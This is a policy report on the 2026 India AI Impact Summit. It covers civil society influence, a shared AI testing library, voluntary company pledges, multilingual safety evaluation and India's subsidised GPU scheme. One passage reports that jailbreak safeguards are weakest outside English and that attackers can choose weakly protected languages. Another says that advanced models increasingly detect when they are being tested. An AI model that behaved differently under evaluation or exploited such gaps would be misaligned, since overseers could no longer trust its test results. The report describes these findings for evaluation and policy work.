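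Civil society groups used the opportunities they had to take part. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, worked with a research centre at the National Law University Delhi to bring nearly 50 academic and civil society leaders to New Delhi, mostly from developing countries. More than 400 people joined their discussions. The Indian organisation IT for Change held a dialogue on public data with the Australian government. Globethics, an ethics foundation, ran a roundtable on trust, and its director thanked India for returning the conversation to social empowerment, according to Globethics' *Landmark Global South Summit calls for democratic AI governance* (2026). Mozilla rejects the claim that safety disappeared from the summit, saying that people discussed harms they could already document, such as bias and online abuse.

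Krishnan's defence that opening the summit to the public democratised it is partly convincing. A student from a small town could question an expert she would otherwise never meet. The publicity may matter even more. *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, by the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, notes that television coverage in India and Brazil introduced many people to the summits for the first time. Voters who have heard of the summits can ask their governments what they agreed to. But attending an exhibition gives visitors no direct power over an international text.

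### Whether civil society changed an official text

Some requests from civil society do have a counterpart in the summit's texts.

| Request | Who pressed for it | What the official texts contain |
|---|---|---|
| A larger role for open source | Mozilla and other advocates | The declaration accepts that open-source applications can help "where appropriate" |
| A role for civil society in governance | Mago and Tewari | The declaration favours a "multistakeholder" approach but sets out no procedure |
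| Early involvement of affected communities | Mago and Tewari | The inclusion alliance promotes AI that is "inclusive by design" |
| Fair pay and protection for data workers | Mago and Tewari | Nothing in the declaration |

These matches are weak evidence of influence. France and China also favoured open-source AI, and "multistakeholder" has been common in international texts about the internet for two decades. Designers can be "inclusive by design" by considering more users without giving them a say. The declaration leaves only one request in the table unaddressed, the one most likely to cost companies money. No public account seems to trace any sentence in the official texts to a civil society proposal.

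There is better evidence that consultation failed. Before the summit, the Global South Alliance, a network of digital rights organisations, wrote to ask for a more formal role. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance* reports that the organisers' approach did not reflect the alliance's recommendations, and that no mechanism linked civil society's contributions to the texts under negotiation. Slides in Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) show that on 6 February, four days before the declaration's wording was essentially final, campaigners still did not know how the negotiators would consider their views.

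The same slides suggest that the working groups were more receptive. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, and its guidance note at that stage mentioned "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits. The declaration mentions the note but not the red lines. The endorsers do recognise the Trusted AI Commons by name, so Data Privacy Brasil goes too far when it writes that the declaration fails to acknowledge this group's work.

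The dates also limit the case against the companies. The chief executives met the leaders on 19 February, nine days after the declaration's text was settled, so nothing they said at the roundtable could have shaped it. If companies influenced the declaration, they did so earlier and in private, with no public record. Their influence is easier to see in the investment deals and the voluntary pledges that 13 of them accepted.

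Governments have a principled reason to keep the drafting to themselves, since voters elect many of them, whereas campaign groups choose their own leaders and often depend on donors. The groups also disagree with one another. The Future of Life Institute wanted much more about extreme risks, while Data Privacy Brasil complained in its slides that existential risk already dominated the discussion at the expense of discrimination and decent work. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) also argues that overcrowding would stop the main track from making progress on governance, and predicts that solutions will come from smaller expert or regional gatherings.

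But the chief executives were also unelected, and they still got their meeting. The critics' requests for Geneva would also leave the final decision with governments. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* asks for a structured role in setting the agenda and drafting the outcomes, travel and visa support, and published summaries of how each contribution affected the result. The summaries would cost little and would let people check claims of influence, including claims about companies' influence if the organisers published company contributions too. They might also encourage groups that now keep quiet to speak up. Data Privacy Brasil reports that some organisations avoided openly criticising recent international meetings for fear of visa trouble.

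The Indian government has since moved some way towards Amnesty's position on binding rules. In July 2026 Krishnan said that AI platforms must follow "safeguards and guardrails", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). By October the government was planning a law. Krishnan pointed to new American limits on access to frontier models as a sign of how thinking had changed, and did not mention the rights groups. It is unclear whether the law will cover the government's own use of AI. If it applies only to companies, people could have less protection from the software used to decide whether they receive food than from chatbots.

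## Whether shared testing tools and company pledges can make AI trustworthy

A government buying software to decide who receives food can first test whether it works, without needing a new law, if it has suitable tools and people who know how to use them. Many poorer countries are short of both. The summit's Safe and Trusted AI working group planned a shared library of such tools. Separately, 13 AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their products and to improve their testing in more languages.

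### From "safety" to "trusted"

Balaraman Ravindran, who had also led the committee behind India's governance guidelines, chaired the group for India, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. The group's task was to turn principles that most governments already accept into practical methods.

The group originally planned an "AI Safety Commons" that would hold datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South. The programme for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), a meeting in Chennai on 11 December 2025, lists a keynote, a panel and a closed roundtable on the plan. CeRAI is the responsible AI centre that Ravindran heads at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The keynote speaker was Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, an American consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

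By 10 February the draft declaration had "Trusted AI Commons" instead, though the planned contents had hardly changed.

### How the Commons would work

The Trusted AI Commons is an open, federated repository, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, which describes the group's framework document. "Federated" normally means that different organisations maintain their own resources, which users find through one shared system. Any country can use the Commons, but its designers had countries with few resources in mind.

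Suppose a state government in Nigeria wants to buy software that decides which families qualify for food aid. It could use each kind of resource in the Commons for a different part of the job.

| Resource | What it is | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test cases with agreed answers | Measure how often the software rejects eligible families |
| Evaluation tool | Software that runs tests and records the results | Run thousands of cases quickly |
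| Red-teaming framework | A plan for people to make a system fail on purpose | Try misspelt names and missing documents |
| Bias-mitigation method | A technique for reducing unfair differences between groups | Help the supplier correct a high error rate for one group |
| Auditing instrument | A procedure for inspecting a system | Review a sample of rejected claims every few months |

The officials would first require bidders, in the tender, to let them test the product. They would then adapt the benchmark, because one from Brazil would contain the wrong names, documents and languages. Next they might run 1,000 cases of families who should qualify, 900 in English and 100 in Hausa. If the software wrongly rejected 18 of the English cases and 30 of the Hausa ones, its error rate would be 2 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Hausa, although the overall rate of 4.8 per cent might look acceptable.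 The officials could refuse to buy the software, have the supplier fix it, or send every Hausa claim to a person.

India hosts a small secretariat for the Commons, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the resources. By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had endorsed its framework. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, which did not endorse the declaration. The United States endorsed the declaration but not the Commons. Its absence matters less than it would from a treaty, because American researchers and companies can presumably still contribute tools.

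CPPR regards access to shared benchmarks as a real gain for a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania, which might otherwise have no means of checking what it buys. But the framework does not require its endorsers to test anything, nor does it give them the right to inspect a supplier's model. The Nigerian officials could inspect the model only if they insisted on that right in the contract. They would also need staff, which a repository cannot supply, to adapt the tests and interpret the results.

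Another difficulty with the Commons is that questions from a public benchmark can end up in the data developers use to train new models, which then score well because they have already seen the answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, recommends protected test sets and regular replacement of old questions. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers are especially hard to share, because the questions can contain information that would help an attacker. An open library is therefore much better suited to finding bias and everyday errors than to finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

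### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February and called twelve company leaders to the stage. He described two voluntary pledges, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

Under the pledge on usage, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI. The aim is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. A company might report, for example, what share of Indian users' requests concern programming. A labour ministry could use such figures to see which occupations are adopting AI fastest. It would still need employment surveys to find out whether a call centre had dismissed half its staff, because a chatbot's records don't show what happens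 to its users' jobs. The ministry would also depend on each company's choice of what to count.

Under the pledge on evaluation, companies will improve how they test their systems in different languages and contexts, especially in the Global South. They can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Vaishnaw did not mention a number of languages or a minimum score, so a company that already tests in Hindi could claim progress by adding a test in Tamil.

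*India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a summary by the American consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of the 13 signatories. Seven are foreign, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are Indian: BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket.

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for severe risks by the time of the Paris summit, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They set no such thresholds in New Delhi, so Fortune (2026) somewhat overstated the new pledges by calling them "safety commitments".

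### Why tests in English miss failures

At a session in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, her home country. A pregnant woman tells a health chatbot in her own language that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. Her words literally mean that she has thrown away water. A model that cannot interpret the local expression could miss the emergency, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A test in English would not reveal the fault, because an English speaker would use the standard phrase.

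Sibande was describing a danger, not a test result, but government institutes have found similar weaknesses. Before the summit, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with official bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards against five categories of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially in languages other than English. Its summary gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

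Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because experts cannot read them all. In the test, these automatic grades differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A developer who relied on the automatic grades could believe that a model was safe in Telugu when it was not, or waste time on faults that did not exist.

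Japanese is a surprise there because developers have an enormous amount of Japanese text to train on, so the problem is evidently not limited to languages with little written material. Telugu is the main language of Telangana, the state whose welfare system excluded people who needed help. India is not on the forum's list of participants, although the test covered one of the country's largest languages.

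It is not yet clear why safeguards weaken outside English. The cause may be the model itself, because developers do most safety training in English, or the filters that companies add when they release it. The cause matters because a company can improve a filter without retraining the model, but a better filter would not protect people who run an open-weight model without it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants testers to examine the model and the finished product separately.

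A Singaporean government agency instead asked more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to try to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and they succeeded more than 1,000 times. Because the participants were looking for stereotypes, this does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. But people who know a culture can find faults that a fixed test does not cover.

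### Making better tests

Translated English tests may still omit topics that matter in India. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written in the West may have little on it. A model could then pass a Hindi translation of that test without being able to answer what Indian patients most need to know. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for tests that local experts and future users help to write.

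Some signatories were already working this way. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026), a post by two Microsoft executives, describes an expansion of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. Microsoft and its partners are preparing 7,000 prompts that combine text and images in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean, and are writing them for local conditions from the start. Microsoft Research is also developing a method called Samiksha with Karya, an Indian organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project. They consulted India's community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long they want answers to be.

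This approach should produce much better tests, but it is slow. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Masakhane African Languages Hub is working on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000. Specialised tests are even harder to build, since a biosecurity test in Swahili needs people who know both biology and Swahili well.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. Developers would test their models fully in the most important languages and more simply in a larger group, and would set a minimum level of safety for the rest. This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but it works less well against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever language has the weakest safeguards, even one with few speakers. The forum accepts that tests of resistance to attack must cover more languages than ordinary use would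 justify.

### The Global South network

On 20 February, researchers launched a network to do some of this work. It appeared in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders announced it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, so this name lost the word "safety" too. According to The Asia Group, the network's members include 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere. The five founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps.

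Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent organisations that work near the people using AI could fill part of the gap, because they see problems that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the following year:

- **Languages:** benchmarks for AI in more languages, with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project.
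- **Gender:** a classification of harms to women, as the basis for a database of incidents.
- **Procurement:** work to help governments use test results when they buy AI.
- **Methods:** better ways to evaluate AI, starting with its effects on labour markets.
- **Health:** tests of whether language models give doctors what they need.

The procurement project could have the most effect, because companies have more reason to care about a lost contract than about a poor score in a research paper. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government can create a penalty by refusing to buy a product that fails a test.

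Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, welcomed the network but called it "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only member from the Global South in the international network of AI safety institutes. He listed four gaps: too few people who can red-team, too little compute for researchers, tests that do not fit local languages and cultures, and the power of a few institutions to decide which risks count. Many of his colleagues also had to test models from the outside because developers gave them no deeper access.

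Aneja's projects directly address the language gap and partly address the shortage of testers, but they do not provide compute or access to models. A coalition of research institutions can ask companies for both but cannot require companies to provide them.

Abhishek Singh, who leads the IndiaAI Mission, hoped the network would help companies keep their pledges, and promised to support it. Aneja said that an Indian government body, apparently the AI Safety Institute, would join the steering committee. This could help the researchers' findings influence official policy, but it may also make it awkward for them to criticise the Indian government's systems. Ravindran may face the same difficulty, since he chaired the working group, runs a founding partner of the network and advises the government on AI policy. His involvement should at least reduce duplication, which he worried about at the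 launch because several other safety networks were starting at the same time.

### What tests can and cannot detect

Tests work best on faults that someone can describe in advance and reproduce. Officials can count how often a system rejects eligible families, gives wrong medical advice in Hindi or answers a request it should refuse. They can repeat the count after an update, compare suppliers and publish the results. For most of the software that governments buy, this would be much better than taking the supplier's word.

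Some harms appear only after people have used a product for months. Sibande said she uses an AI companion as a therapist and asked how anyone would notice if she became too dependent on it. That could happen even if none of its answers were wrong. To detect it, researchers would have to follow users over time, which costs far more than running a benchmark.

Other harms depend on where a tool is used. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. Testing the tool's farming advice would not reveal this risk, though someone who knew the community might notice it immediately.

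Tests are also less reliable for the most advanced models because these models increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Bengio's report had found. Testing in more languages will not solve this problem, which is part of the wider dispute over severe risk.

An accurate test protects people only if someone acts on the result. Partnership on AI argues that technical tools are necessary but that governments also need wider legal, social and political reforms. If the Nigerian officials find the 30 per cent error rate and buy the software anyway, the rejected families need a right of appeal. CPPR makes a similar point about the Commons, which includes no binding agreement to audit systems in use.

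The independence of testers matters for the same reason. Bhatia and colleagues note that some companies choose which outside researchers get access to their models. Bhatia's group wants legal protection for anyone who tests a model in good faith, and detailed results published regularly even when the company did the testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all signed the New Delhi pledges, have since agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors. Those audits could make the companies' claims more credible, but the accord is mainly about internal controls, and an auditor could approve these without checking how a model behaves in Telugu.

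### Whether the companies will keep their promises

The pledge to publish usage findings is easier for outsiders to check than the pledge on languages. The companies are due to publish their findings by the next summit, according to The Asia Group, which means by 21 June 2027, so none was late in December 2026. The summary gives no date for the work on languages, so a company can say indefinitely that it is making progress.

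Experience suggests that deadlines help. In early February 2025, days before the deadline at the Paris summit, Meta and Microsoft published the severe-risk frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Several other signatories missed the deadline, but having one let outsiders see who was late. Companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 onward, mostly without deadlines, have a more uneven record. The largest developers have generally shown the most evidence of keeping their commitments. Companies have disclosed especially little about how they protect model weights from theft.

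Microsoft was well placed to keep both New Delhi pledges before it made them. It already published reports on AI diffusion, which found that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South. Smith and Crampton also promised data for an AI adoption index that the World Bank was preparing. AILuminate and Samiksha count towards the pledge on languages. Smith and Crampton announced all this two days before the pledges, so it is evidence that Microsoft was already doing the work rather than that the summit changed its plans.

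In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also published large studies of how people use their chatbots. At the summit Anthropic announced tests of its models for local uses with Karya, the farming organisation Digital Green and Adalat AI, the non-profit behind the court transcription tool. Cohere released open-weight models that cover more than 70 languages. These models are useful, but a model that can write in a language may still be unsafe in it, so Cohere would need to publish test results to fulfil its pledge.

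Sarvam AI, one of the Indian signatories, has new models that cover 22 Indian languages. Its business depends on those models working well, so it has a stronger commercial reason to test in those languages than a company whose customers mostly write in English. A small developer may find the usage pledge harder to keep, since it has fewer users to report on and fewer staff to analyse the data.

Commercial interest probably favours the same few languages everywhere. Hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi, so any company that wants to sell in India will test in it even without a pledge. A language with 200,000 speakers offers almost no return, and a pledge would make the most difference to its speakers. The companies have not yet said publicly at the summit which of these smaller languages they will cover.

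Signatories can report their progress through the Hiroshima framework, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers. Companies can file at any time, and the OECD publishes their reports online, where researchers can compare them. Its next review will also use reports received by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The reports would be much more useful if each listed the languages tested, the error rate in each and who graded the answers. The Swiss hosts could ask for these details before June 2027 without negotiating a new agreement. A company that gave no results for Telugu, for example, would then have to explain why.

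## Whether shared compute, data and models reduce dependence

Testing tools help a government judge the AI it buys, but its researchers and companies also need resources to build their own. The summit's working group on Democratizing AI Resources addressed this need, and India offered its subsidised compute scheme as an example. The scheme has made computing time much cheaper for Indian start-ups and universities, but by October 2026 officials were saying that too few people in India were using it.

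### What "democratizing AI resources" meant

India chaired the group with Kenya and Egypt, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The Indian chair was Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, who had earlier worked on the technology behind Aadhaar. More than 30 countries took part, according to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a Carnegie India podcast (Singh and Garg, 2026).

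The organisers set out the group's subject in the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*, an invitation to a video call on 6 November 2025. They named compute, datasets, foundation models and skilled people as "foundational" resources. They wanted countries to pool some of these and treat them as public goods, much as India had done with its digital identity and payment systems.

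Data and models are much easier to share than compute. Anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it. An hour on a GPU goes to one user, and somebody has to pay for the chip and the electricity. A government can therefore share a model by giving permission, but to share compute it has to pay for more or give up some of its own.

Garg said that most countries the group consulted wanted "agency" in AI as well as access to it. Kenya, for example, has access if its teachers can use an American chatbot, and agency if its own developers can change the system, keep it running and decide what it is for. More access can make a country more dependent if all of it comes from one foreign supplier.

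### The charter and the MAITRI platform

According to Singh and colleagues, the group's main text, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, aims to promote access to the foundational resources, support innovation that suits local needs, and make countries' AI ecosystems more resilient. The declaration describes the charter as "voluntary and non-binding", so endorsers don't have to provide computing time, data or money.

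Some accounts overstate support for the charter. Harvard's Ash Center writes that the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration endorsed the charter, but they only took note of it. Counts of the endorsers give either 22 countries or 25 countries and organisations. Both would be right if three of the 25 are organisations, though some governments may have joined late. Singh and colleagues give the total but don't name the endorsers, which matters because a charter on sharing compute means more if countries with plenty of it have endorsed it.

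India had joined a similar pledge a year earlier. In February 2025, India and nine other countries, including France, Kenya and Nigeria, adopted a charter on AI in the public interest, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. That charter also favoured open public goods and called for accountability and democratic participation.

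The group's more practical idea was MAITRI, a platform for countries to share compute, data and models. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg described a set of modules that each country could adopt or adapt. For example, a ministry might take the data catalogue and leave out the compute exchange. MAITRI was still a proposal in February, and in May Garg told Carnegie India that the real work was only beginning.

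### How India's compute scheme works

Private companies buy and own most of the GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission offers. They keep the chips in their own data centres and bid to supply time on them by the hour. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price in the scheme. Start-ups, researchers and universities apply for time, and the government pays part of the bill.

After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged nearly 115 rupees (about $1.24) per GPU-hour, and around 140 rupees for high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100, according to *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026). Users pay about 65 rupees (70 cents), according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). On these averages, the government covers a little over 40 per cent of the cost.

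Suppose a start-up in Pune wants to train a small speech model on 64 GPUs for 30 days. The 46,080 GPU-hours would cost about 3 million rupees ($32,000) at the subsidised price and 5.3 million ($57,000) at the average bid. The saving could pay for another engineer or two. The subsidy would matter less to a large company, which can negotiate its own discounts.

The Indian government was set to take a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in the model developer Sarvam AI in exchange for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the company's reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Developers that receive support to build foundation models keep the intellectual property.

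The scheme makes Indian developers less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but India still depends on chips from the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. If the United States stopped exports, the GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep working. Sahdev expects a GPU to be out of date within a few years and close to scrap in about eight. India's existing chips would give it several years to find another supplier, but would not make it self-sufficient.

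### How much compute India has

The government approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) and has raised its ambitions several times since.

| Date | GPUs | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 or more | Original target |
| First bidding round | 18,693 | GPUs that ten companies agreed to supply |
| February 2026 | Over 38,000 | Total in the scheme at the time of the summit |
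| February 2026 | 20,000 | Further GPUs announced during the summit |
| October 2026 | 10,000 | GPUs sought in the latest bidding round |
| End of 2026 | 100,000 | Target announced around the summit |

The figure of 38,000 comes from the Press Information Bureau, and Sahdev still used it in August. The government does not appear to have published a higher total since. Even if all 10,000 GPUs in the latest round were already running, the scheme would have about 48,000, less than half the target for the end of 2026. India will almost certainly miss the target unless officials count GPUs that private companies run outside the scheme.

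The American company xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 GPUs, more than five times as many as India's national scheme had a year later. The gap in computing power usable for training a large model is even wider, because Colossus was built as one machine. India's GPUs are of several types and spread among 14 companies, so no developer could use all of them together.

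This comparison is partly unfair to the scheme because most of its users are not trying to build a frontier model. A team adapting an open-weight model to Marathi court documents may need only a few dozen GPUs for some weeks, so 38,000 is a large number for that kind of work.

### Why so many GPUs stand idle

In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running continuously, 38,000 GPUs would provide that much compute in just over ten days. The total may exclude time given to developers of India's own foundation models, who are probably the heaviest users, but it still suggests that ordinary applicants use very little of the capacity.

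An official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The suppliers had asked to sell their spare GPU time abroad to stay profitable, and the government agreed. It also changed the terms of the latest bidding round. It will now buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply.

This moves the risk of low demand from the companies to taxpayers, who would pay for any hours that the government buys but nobody uses. If the government bought every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years at the earlier average price, it would spend about 50 billion rupees ($540 million), nearly half of the mission's original budget. It may well buy fewer hours or pay less.

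Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, had raised a similar worry at the summit, that countries would build data centres and then leave them as "white elephants" because they lacked the local data and models that would give people a reason to use them. Sahdev makes a related argument about India's budget, comparing compute to a stove and data to the ingredients. He cites an estimate by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution that more than 40 per cent of the mission's money goes to compute. Sahdev argues that the price of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year without India's help, while nobody else will pay to record the country's smaller languages.

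He is probably right that the next rupee would do more good spent on data, at least while GPUs sit idle. But it doesn't follow that the earlier spending was a mistake. A researcher with excellent recordings in a tribal language still needs GPUs to train a model on them, and with a three-year grant she can't wait five years for the price to fall.

Vaishnaw promised industry leaders in July that India would add compute because it was "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what officials said three months later, but both could be true if a few large developers want thousands of the newest chips at once while older or less popular ones sit unused. The government has also ordered its own machine, rated at about 1.1 exaflops, for a public data centre in Delhi. It would probably equal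 only about a thousand high-end GPUs, but no private supplier could withdraw it.

### Sharing compute with other countries

Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said at the summit that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries in the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. India now has spare capacity, and some of its partners need only a small amount.

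Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, told Garg's panel that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. About 285 GPUs running all year would supply the full amount. India's 38,000 GPUs could supply it in under three days, and at the average Indian bid those hours would cost roughly $3 million. Gitau's estimate must leave out much of the commercial demand on a continent of more than a billion people, but it still suggests that India could help African researchers significantly for very little money.

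Shaun Seow, who runs a philanthropic network in Asia, doubted that countries could share compute over long distances. He said that signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for some services. But that delay hardly matters for a training job that takes a week. His other objection, that many countries require companies to process certain data domestically, is more serious. A Kenyan hospital might be unable to send patient records to Mumbai even if the computing time were free.

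Before the summit, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed that India give partner countries "compute credits" for its public supercomputers. Under the plan that officials described in October, Indian companies will instead sell spare computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates, which will be higher than the prices in the scheme. This helps the companies and gives African buyers one more supplier. But a university in Nairobi that cannot afford American cloud prices may not be able to afford Indian ones either.

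### Shared data

India's public data platform, AIKosh, had more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models at the time of the summit, according to the Press Information Bureau. These totals are a poor measure of usefulness, since one large collection of carefully labelled speech can be more useful than a thousand spreadsheets. The most important public data are probably language data, including BHASHINI's.

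In July, industry leaders proposed that universities also set up "data trusts", each holding sensitive Indian data for one sector and deciding who may use them and how. Vaishnaw said a pilot could begin at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad. A trust for health data might let a start-up train a model on X-rays inside a secure system without downloading them. Tisné called the lack of progress on this kind of sharing "a complete tragedy", and said he had not seen a data trust grow to the size he would like.

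### Whether open resources mostly help large companies

*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the summit's approach to sharing. Chandrasekhar and Ávila both work with the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data. They welcome the declaration's support for open source, but object that governments are opening up resources without deciding who controls them or who pays for their upkeep.

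Large technology companies put most of their money into the two ends of the AI stack, data centres and finished applications. Volunteers and public institutions supply much of what lies between, such as software libraries and freely licensed text. Open licences let anyone use this material for free, so the companies with the most compute and customers can profit from it most.

Suppose an Indian university records 1,000 hours of speech in Santali, a language of eastern India, and publishes them. A start-up in Ranchi and an American company can both download the recordings, but the American company can train a model within days and put it on millions of phones while the start-up is still applying for GPU time. Santali speakers get a better voice service, but from a foreign company, and the start-up may never find a customer.

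Something like this has already happened with larger languages. The Tribune's *Bhashini platform is a key example* (2025) reports that Keyzom Massally of the United Nations Development Programme credited India's public datasets and language models with helping Google and Paytm offer services in several Indian languages. She meant this as praise, but the Google example supports the critics. Paytm, however, is an Indian payments company, so the benefits did not all go to foreign companies.

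Heavy use also costs money. Wikipedia has reported a flood of traffic from programs that collect text for AI companies, and its operators now charge those companies for a faster, more convenient feed, though the articles themselves remain free. Chandrasekhar and Ávila want more arrangements of this kind:

- licences that require companies to give something back, in money or in shared infrastructure;
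- trusts, cooperatives or unions through which the people who supplied the data can decide how others use it;
- public funding for maintenance, as Germany provides for open-source software, perhaps paid for by a levy on AI companies.

Defenders of openness reply that sharing a dataset does not use it up, so Google's copy of the Santali recordings takes nothing from the start-up. They add that Santali speakers are better off with a foreign service than with none. Sharma argues that the lasting economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread, and that open source helps it to spread. Conditions on the use of data can also hurt start-ups more than large companies. A large company can hire lawyers to read a complicated licence, or pay for its own recordings, but a two-person start-up may just give up. The conditions are also difficult to enforce, because a finished model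 does not show which data its developers used.

This reply is convincing about welfare but much less so about dependence. Open data can make Santali speakers better off while also making them more reliant on an American company, and a government has to decide how much that reliance matters. A sensible compromise would be to keep data free for small firms and researchers and charge the largest companies, which are few enough to monitor. The declaration's endorsers took no position on this.

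Chandrasekhar and Ávila also note that governments are making firmer promises in trade agreements than at the summit. They write that recent agreements, including one between India and the United States, protect the free flow of data and companies' trade secrets without any real commitment to transfer technology. If they are right, India may find it harder to attach conditions to its public data than the summit's language suggests.

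### Bargaining power instead of self-sufficiency

Shared resources mainly change who can use AI within India and do less to change India's position among other countries. Konark Bhandari addresses this problem in an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues. He comments on *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser. The paper proposes common standards for describing data, then shared access to datasets that stay with their owners, and eventually a coordinated exchange for compute. Bhandari finds the proposal thoughtful but domestic in focus.

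He wants India to become hard to replace at some step in the AI hardware supply chain, rather than try to make everything itself. A country that cut India off would then also hurt itself, so India could bargain for chips instead of asking for them as a favour.

Bhandari's main candidate is packaging and testing central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs in a data centre. Demand for CPUs is growing as companies move from training models to running them for customers, and packaging CPUs is far easier than making the most advanced GPUs. He adds that India already assembles many of Apple's phones, with exports worth $50 billion, and could try to move from there into Apple's chip supply.

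The weakness of this plan is that other countries can easily take over a step that India can easily learn. Malaysia, Taiwan and China already package chips on a large scale. If India threatened to stop, its customers would struggle for a few months and then switch to other suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has bargaining power because nobody else can make its most advanced machines, and it took decades to reach that position. India would also find it awkward to threaten its partners in Pax Silica, who say they reject "weaponised dependency".

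Packaging could still be a good first step, since it would train workers and attract suppliers. The government seems to agree that India should do more than assemble. In August 2026 it launched a second chip programme worth 1.27 trillion rupees (about $14 billion), which covers design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials, according to Business Today's *Semicon 2.0 notified* (2026). The programme's budget is about twelve times that of the IndiaAI Mission. Three of the 12 chip projects the government approved under the first programme had begun commercial production by August.

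### What would show that dependence is falling

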